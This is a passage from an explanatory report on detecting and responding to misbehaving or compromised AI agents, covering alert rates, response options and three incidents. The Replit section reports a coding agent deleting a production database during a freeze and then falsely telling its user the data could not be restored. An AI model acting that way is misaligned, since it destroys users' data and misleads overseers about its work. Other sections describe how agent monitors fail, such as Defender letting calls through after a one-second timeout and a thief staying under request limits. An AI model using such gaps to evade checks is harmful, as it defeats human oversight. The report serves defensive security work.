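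Many false alarms can have a single cause. The security company Sophos examined cases where its rules against credential theft had blocked activity started by AI agents. One rule, which detects programs decrypting login details saved in a browser, accounted for 42.6% of these cases, counted by the number of machines. Sophos traced some of the activity to GStack, a popular pack of skills for agents, whose browsing skill triggers the rule during ordinary use. An exception for that skill would remove many alerts, but it would also let an attacker who took control of the skill decrypt saved logins without triggering the rule.

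Vendors also choose how sensitive to make each detection. Microsoft acknowledges that it once tuned a detection for stolen user tokens to produce more noise than its others. That can be sensible for a serious threat, as long as the security team knows which alerts are more likely to be false.

A company could also use AI to check the alerts. Google says its triage agent takes about a minute to do an analysis that typically takes 30 minutes. This would cut the 505 hours to 17, but only if analysts trusted its verdicts. With 9 true alerts among 1,009, a triage agent that dismissed everything would be right more than 99% of the time. The company should therefore test the agent on known attacks, as well as measure how often it agrees with analysts.

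### Codenotary's 7%

Codenotary sells AgentMon, which monitors agents while they run. In June 2026 the company announced that AgentMon was monitoring more than three million interactions a day for its customers and flagging about 7% of them, or 210,000, as security, compliance or operational anomalies. By July it was monitoring more than five million a day, according to *Codenotary launches AgentMon 3 for AI agent security* (Salivio, 2026).

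The announcement calls the 210,000 interactions "potentially unsafe or non-compliant". The 7% is an alert rate and does not show how many alerts were true. If one interaction in 10,000 were harmful, as in the example above, there would be 300 a day. Even if AgentMon caught all of them, only 0.14% of its alerts would be true. If half the flagged interactions were unsafe, customers would have a far more serious problem, but the alert rate would still be 7%.

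The flags also cover very different events. Salivio (2026) reports in *Codenotary flags 210,000 risky AI agent actions daily* that most had no link to conventional malware or outside attackers. A repeated timeout and a leaked customer list could both count as anomalies, although perhaps only the leak would need a security analyst.

An interaction is also smaller than a run. If each of the five tool calls in Dana's renewal-letter run counted as an interaction, and each had an independent 7% chance of a flag, about 30% of such runs would contain at least one flag. Flags probably cluster, with one faulty agent causing thousands, so the 7% figure cannot show what share of runs, agents or companies had a problem. Codenotary's customers may also differ from other companies, and the number of harmful interactions that AgentMon missed is unknown.

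Salesforce's security team reports a much lower alert rate. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) describes a system that produces fewer than 30 alerts a day from 1.8 million agent prompts, according to a summary of the conference talk. That is less than one alert per 60,000 prompts, compared with one per 14 interactions at Codenotary. Analysts could check 30 alerts in 15 hours, whereas Codenotary's customers would together need 105,000 hours a day to check theirs by hand.

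The Salesforce system monitors agents' actions without reading customers' prompts, so it may suit companies that cannot accept Google's requirement to record them. But a low alert rate does not prove that a detector is good, because the easiest way to reduce alerts is to miss more attacks. Zavrak's detector, described in the previous section, became much less accurate without the text of tool calls.

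### Log, ask, restrict or stop

Suppose a detector flags Dana's assistant because it has opened a second customer's account. The company can respond in four ways.

| Response | What happens | Cost if the alert is wrong | Risk if the alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The run continues, and an analyst may look at it later | Storage and the analyst's time | The harm continues until someone acts |
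| Ask a person | The assistant waits for someone to approve the next step | A delay and an interruption | The person may approve without reading, or may be the culprit |
| Restrict | The assistant can write drafts but not send them | Finished letters wait to go out | The assistant can still misuse its remaining permissions |
| Stop | The run ends, or the company disables the assistant | Work is lost, perhaps for every user | Anything already sent or copied stays with the recipient |

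The best person to ask depends on the threat. Dana would probably notice if a hidden instruction sent the assistant to the wrong account. But if Dana were copying customer data for a competitor, Dana would approve the request, so the question should go to someone else. The number of requests each person gets also matters. A team of five handling all 1,000 false alarms a day would get 200 each and would soon approve them by habit. If 2,000 employees shared the alarms, each would see one every other day and might still read it.

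A company can limit interruptions by asking a person to confirm only certain actions. Google's tool for agents that operate a computer lets developers choose which actions, such as financial transactions, need confirmation, and lets administrators make some confirmations compulsory.

Restrictions can also apply to single actions. Google's semantic governance policies, in public preview since June, check each proposed tool call against the user's request and business rules written in plain English, and the policy engine can deny the call. A dry-run mode records the decisions without enforcing them, so a company can count the wrong denials before they affect anyone's work.

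Stopping an agent is the most disruptive response to a false alarm. In Entra, an administrator can disable an agent, which prevents all of its sign-ins. A Microsoft-managed policy can also automatically block agents with a high risk rating. At a company with 50 agents, the 1% detector would raise about 20 false alerts a day for each agent, and any one of them would stop the agent if the company disabled agents at every alert. Ending only the flagged run does less damage but can leave a task half done. If the assistant had sent the letter but not yet recorded it, the next run might send it again.

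If a detector raises 1,000 false alerts for every 9 true ones, stopping runs automatically is worthwhile only if each harmful run would have done at least 111 times as much damage as a needless stop. With 10 false alerts for every 9 true ones, the ratio falls to about 1.1. A company might therefore let an unreliable detector stop a large payment, but for a draft letter it would be better to log the alert or ask someone.

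The company also has to decide what feedback to give the detector after an investigation. In Entra, administrators can select "confirm safe" for an agent, so that the system avoids flagging similar activity, or "dismiss risk", which closes the alert but still allows similar activity to be flagged. Suppose an analyst investigates a quarterly review of 41 accounts and finds that Dana's manager had requested it. "Dismiss risk" is the better choice, because an employee who copied 41 accounts without permission would produce much the same activity.

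### Harm that happens before the alert

Google analyses sessions in the background so that the agent doesn't have to wait, and all six of Microsoft's detections in Entra are offline, so neither can prevent the action that causes an alert. If each call in the inventory example took two seconds, the agent would have the whole catalogue in 100 seconds, probably before anyone had read the finding. An alert about Dana's letter would arrive after the letter had reached the customer. The company could apologise, correct the prices and stop the next letter, but the customer would already have seen another company's prices. Late detection is more useful against harm that builds up, such as the loss of data when an agent copies a few records every night.

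A check can prevent a single harmful action only if it runs before that action. Microsoft offers such a check for Copilot Studio agents through its security product, Defender, which inspects each tool call before it runs. If Defender finds the prompt suspicious, it blocks the call, notifies the user and raises an alert. The advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that if Defender doesn't respond within one second, the agent continues as if the call had been approved.

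This default keeps agents working when Defender is slow, but it also lets their actions through unchecked. One second is also a tight limit for careful analysis. The language models in Advani's tests took more than half a second to judge a run, so there would be no time for a second check.

Checking one call at a time can also miss a pattern. In the inventory example, every call asks for 100 items, as the user requested, so a check before each call might allow all 50 calls. The company could prevent this without a detector by limiting the inventory tool to, say, 500 items per session. A warehouse manager who needed the full list would then have to ask for an exception.

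## What the records showed in three incidents

In a real incident, nobody has labelled the harmful actions in advance, so an investigator has to find them in whatever logs remain. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database. The next month, thieves used a chat agent's credentials to copy customer data from hundreds of companies. In October 2026, attackers used an internal AI tool in the course of stealing $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Some events in all three cases look like obvious warnings, but only because we now know what happened next.

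### The theft through Drift's credentials

Drift is a chat agent, sold by Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Cloudflare used it as a contact channel and connected it with a token to Salesforce, where Cloudflare keeps its customer-support cases. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to clients, reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders had entered its development platform between March and June 2025 and stolen such tokens. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the thefts from Salesforce customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August and may have affected more than 700 organisations.

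Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of its own case, with most of the thief's actions timed to the second.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The thief signs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and lists every type of record in it |
| 13 August, 19:33 | The thief looks up how support cases are structured and runs a broad query on them |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | The thief counts accounts, contacts and users, studies how staff handle cases, and checks the limits on requests |
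| 16 August, 19:28 | The thief counts the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 | The thief signs in from a new address and copies the text of the cases in just over three minutes |
| 17 August, 11:15 | The thief deletes the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft cuts the connections between Drift and Salesforce for all its customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare begins a full investigation and disables the Drift account |
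| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies the affected customers |

Cloudflare therefore learned of the theft from its suppliers rather than its own monitoring, 11 days after the first sign-in and six days after the export. In a public notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but gave no indication that anyone had already stolen tokens, Krebs on Security (2025) reported. Salesloft first said that the exposure was limited to customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, but Google found that it was wider, according to CyberScoop.

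The stolen cases contained contact details and anything customers had typed or pasted into them, including passwords and keys. Cloudflare searched its copy of the text and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

### Which logs survived

The thief deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished. Cloudflare calls the job the primary evidence, but its staff still reconstructed the attack from "residual logs", which it does not identify. The logs must have been detailed, because the published timeline includes IP addresses, the text of queries and the deletion. The stolen token evidently let the thief delete the job but not the record of the requests that created and deleted it. thenote.app's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a summary of Google's advisory, likewise reports that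 logs remained available after the thieves deleted their query jobs.

Drift's own records would have been far less useful. The thief could use the token without talking to the chat agent or tricking its model, so even a complete trace of Drift's conversations with Cloudflare's visitors would contain none of the queries in the timeline. A detector using only the agent's traces would have missed the theft. Salesforce received every request, which supports the earlier advice to build an agent's baseline from the logs of the systems it acts on.

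Cloudflare also checked sign-in records, data from employees' computers and network logs before concluding that the thief had reached only the support cases. It could not have established that from the Salesforce logs alone, because they would not show activity in its other systems.

### How the thief's queries differed from Drift's

Cloudflare has not published the queries that Drift normally made, so any comparison is partly guesswork. Software that passes website chats to a support team would presumably create or look up a few records at a time, and would have little need to count every user or copy every case. The table assumes that Drift normally worked this way and applies some simple checks in hindsight.

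| Check on the Drift account | First event it would flag | Warning before the bulk export | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New IP address | Sign-in on 12 August | 4½ days | Salesloft moves its software to other servers |
| New kind of request | List of record types on 12 August | 4½ days | Salesloft updates Drift |
| Unusually large result | Broad query on 13 August | More than 3½ days | Someone sets up a new report |
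| First bulk export | Export on 17 August | None | Staff move data to another system |

Cloudflare would have had about three minutes to read an alert about the bulk export and cut the connection. The earlier events left much more time, but each was weaker evidence. For example, the first address belonged to Amazon's cloud, where many legitimate suppliers run their software. A new address combined with a request to list every type of record would have been more suspicious than either event alone.

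A volume limit might have missed the theft. Cloudflare believes the thief checked Salesforce's request limits to stay within them and avoid detection. A limit based on Drift's own past activity would have been harder to discover. Nobody outside Cloudflare can estimate how many false alarms such a limit would have caused, because that depends on how much Drift's activity varied from day to day.

Some of Cloudflare's advice avoids this problem, such as accepting a supplier's connection only from approved IP addresses and binding each session so that nobody can use it elsewhere. Either measure would probably have made a stolen token fail on the thief's machine, without an analyst having to interpret an alert. Cloudflare also recommends monitoring for large exports and unfamiliar sign-in locations, but warns that logs of traffic between two outside suppliers can be hard to capture.

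On 9 August, the thief tried to check whether a Cloudflare customer's token was valid, and Cloudflare does not know where that token came from. Cloudflare's account also does not explain how Salesforce and Salesloft discovered the theft, so other companies cannot tell which signal revealed it.

### Replit's agent and the deleted database

Cloudflare could trust its evidence because the thief had not written it, but in the Replit case the most widely quoted account of the damage came from the agent that caused it.

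In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on social media that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the application's real data, during a freeze in which it was supposed to change nothing. The agent told him that it had panicked and that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the deletion and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

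The agent's statements need different kinds of evidence.

| Agent's statement | What could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the data | The state of the database, and Replit's records | True |
| Nobody could restore the data | An attempt to restore it | False |
| It had acted because it panicked | No log records this directly | Unknown |

An agent's explanation can therefore help direct an investigator to a particular command or file, but the investigator should then check the system itself. If Lemkin had believed the agent about the rollback, a temporary loss of data could have become permanent. A fluent confession is no more reliable, even when part of it is true. The agent produced this one after the event, in answer to a question.

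A statistical baseline would have added little here, because any command that changes the production database during a freeze breaks the rule, whether or not the agent has run similar commands before. The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had access to the database. Removing that access would have enforced the freeze. An alert after the deletion could only have helped Lemkin start the recovery sooner.

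The public evidence consists mainly of Lemkin's posts, screenshots of the conversation and Masad's statements. It doesn't include the database's command log, so outsiders can't establish the exact sequence of commands or what the agent had read just before it acted. They also can't tell whether it deleted the data because it misunderstood the freeze, lost track of it or mistook the production database for a test copy. The evidence is still enough to reject the agent's claim about recovery.

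System records can mislead an investigator too, as Copilot's missing audit entries did. But a database log is unlikely to contain the same errors as the agent's account, so the investigator can look where the two disagree.

### What Binance published about its internal AI tool

Binance first explained the theft a few hours after it happened, in a *Security Incident Update* posted on 30 October 2026. The update said an attacker had used an engineer's compromised laptop to get into a "service container", an isolated environment in which a program runs. It did not mention AI. A longer report on 3 November added that the attack had taken months to prepare and had involved an internal AI tool.

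| Date | Attackers' actions | What Binance detected |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team installs a tampered developer tool while trying to set up an AI coding tool | The security team notices an anomaly, replaces the computer and changes the credentials |
| September | Another engineer downloads malicious code during a fake job interview | The security software on the computer misses it |
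| 20 October | The attackers use that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers | No reported alert |
| 29 October, 20:05 UTC | The attackers begin moving cryptocurrency out of Binance's wallets | An alert about large transfers, after they have begun |
| 29 October, 23:56 UTC | The last unauthorised transfer goes through | Binance is already trying to contain the theft |

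On one of the computers taken over on 20 October, the attackers found a token that allowed its holder to deploy containers, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run a malicious script. Binance has preliminarily found that they gained access to its signing service, which authorises transfers from its wallets.

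The report contains little about the AI tool itself. Binance wrote that the attackers used the tool and the first computer as a "springboard" (The National, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026), but it did not identify the tool or explain how the attackers used it to control the laptops (Head Topics, *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*). News coverage of the report describes no logs from the tool and no list of its permissions. The tool may not have been an agent, since "AI tool" could mean a chatbot or a shared service for developers.

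Several explanations fit what Binance has published, and each would have left different records.

| Possible explanation | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| The attackers gave the tool instructions through the first engineer's account | Prompts and tool calls in that engineer's name |
| They stole credentials that the tool held | Sign-ins with the tool's identity that match no run of the tool |
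| They changed the tool's software or settings | A record of the change, or a difference from the approved version |

The tool's trace could be as empty as Drift's if the attackers only stole credentials. If they gave the tool instructions, a trace with content capture could be the best evidence in the case. Binance says it has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, which suggests it saw weaknesses in both, although a company might rebuild any system an attacker had touched.

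### Was the AI tool the only novelty?

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, told the *Jerusalem Post* that Binance's AI tool was the new element in the attack. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* summarises his argument that the tampered software, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions did not require a language model. The attackers used Binance's own AI, rather than bringing theirs as experts usually fear.

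Segal is right that the other methods are familiar. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked attacks in 2026, many of which used similar methods. It is harder to judge how new the AI step was without knowing what the tool did. If it only stored a password that worked on colleagues' computers, any badly secured administration tool could have done the same. If the attackers got an agent to use its own permissions against its owners, the case would be much more unusual.

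### Alerts that might have stopped the Binance theft

In hindsight, the best opportunity to detect the attack was on 20 October, nine days before the theft. If the first engineer's account had never before used the AI tool to reach the wallet team's computers, a check for first-time connections could have flagged it. But some internal tools connect to hundreds of computers a day for maintenance, and the same check would produce many false alarms for them. Binance would need the tool's past logs to find out whether this connection would have stood out.

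A check at the signing service would have depended less on past behaviour. Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування* reports that the attackers started transfers outside the normal withdrawal procedure. The service could have refused to sign any transfer that had no matching withdrawal request. Binance presumably also moves money between its own wallets, and those transfers would have needed a separate approval process. An attacker might then have tried to forge the requests, but would have had to get into another system first.

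The alert that did go off came too late to prevent large losses. Five wallets sent 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to the attackers in the first four minutes. As Binance began investigating the large transfers, another wallet sent 18,270 bitcoin. Suspending withdrawals did not stop the theft, because the attackers had also created permissions on the Ethereum blockchain that worked without Binance's withdrawal system. The last transfer came almost four hours after the first.

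Binance's monitoring had worked in June, when its security team detected the tampered software. But by then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were, and replacing a computer could not undo that. The computers they took over in October included one belonging to the same engineer. Binance could have watched the whole wallet team more closely from June onwards, but if it had done the same for every team affected by the 57 attacks it stopped that year, a large part of its engineering staff might have been under special monitoring, and the alerts from the wallet team would have been easier to overlook.

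The findings are preliminary, and Binance has promised an independent review. It has also said it will keep some of its new security measures private. The review could show whether the AI tool acted on the attackers' instructions or merely gave them a way in, but only if the tool's logs from 20 October still exist.
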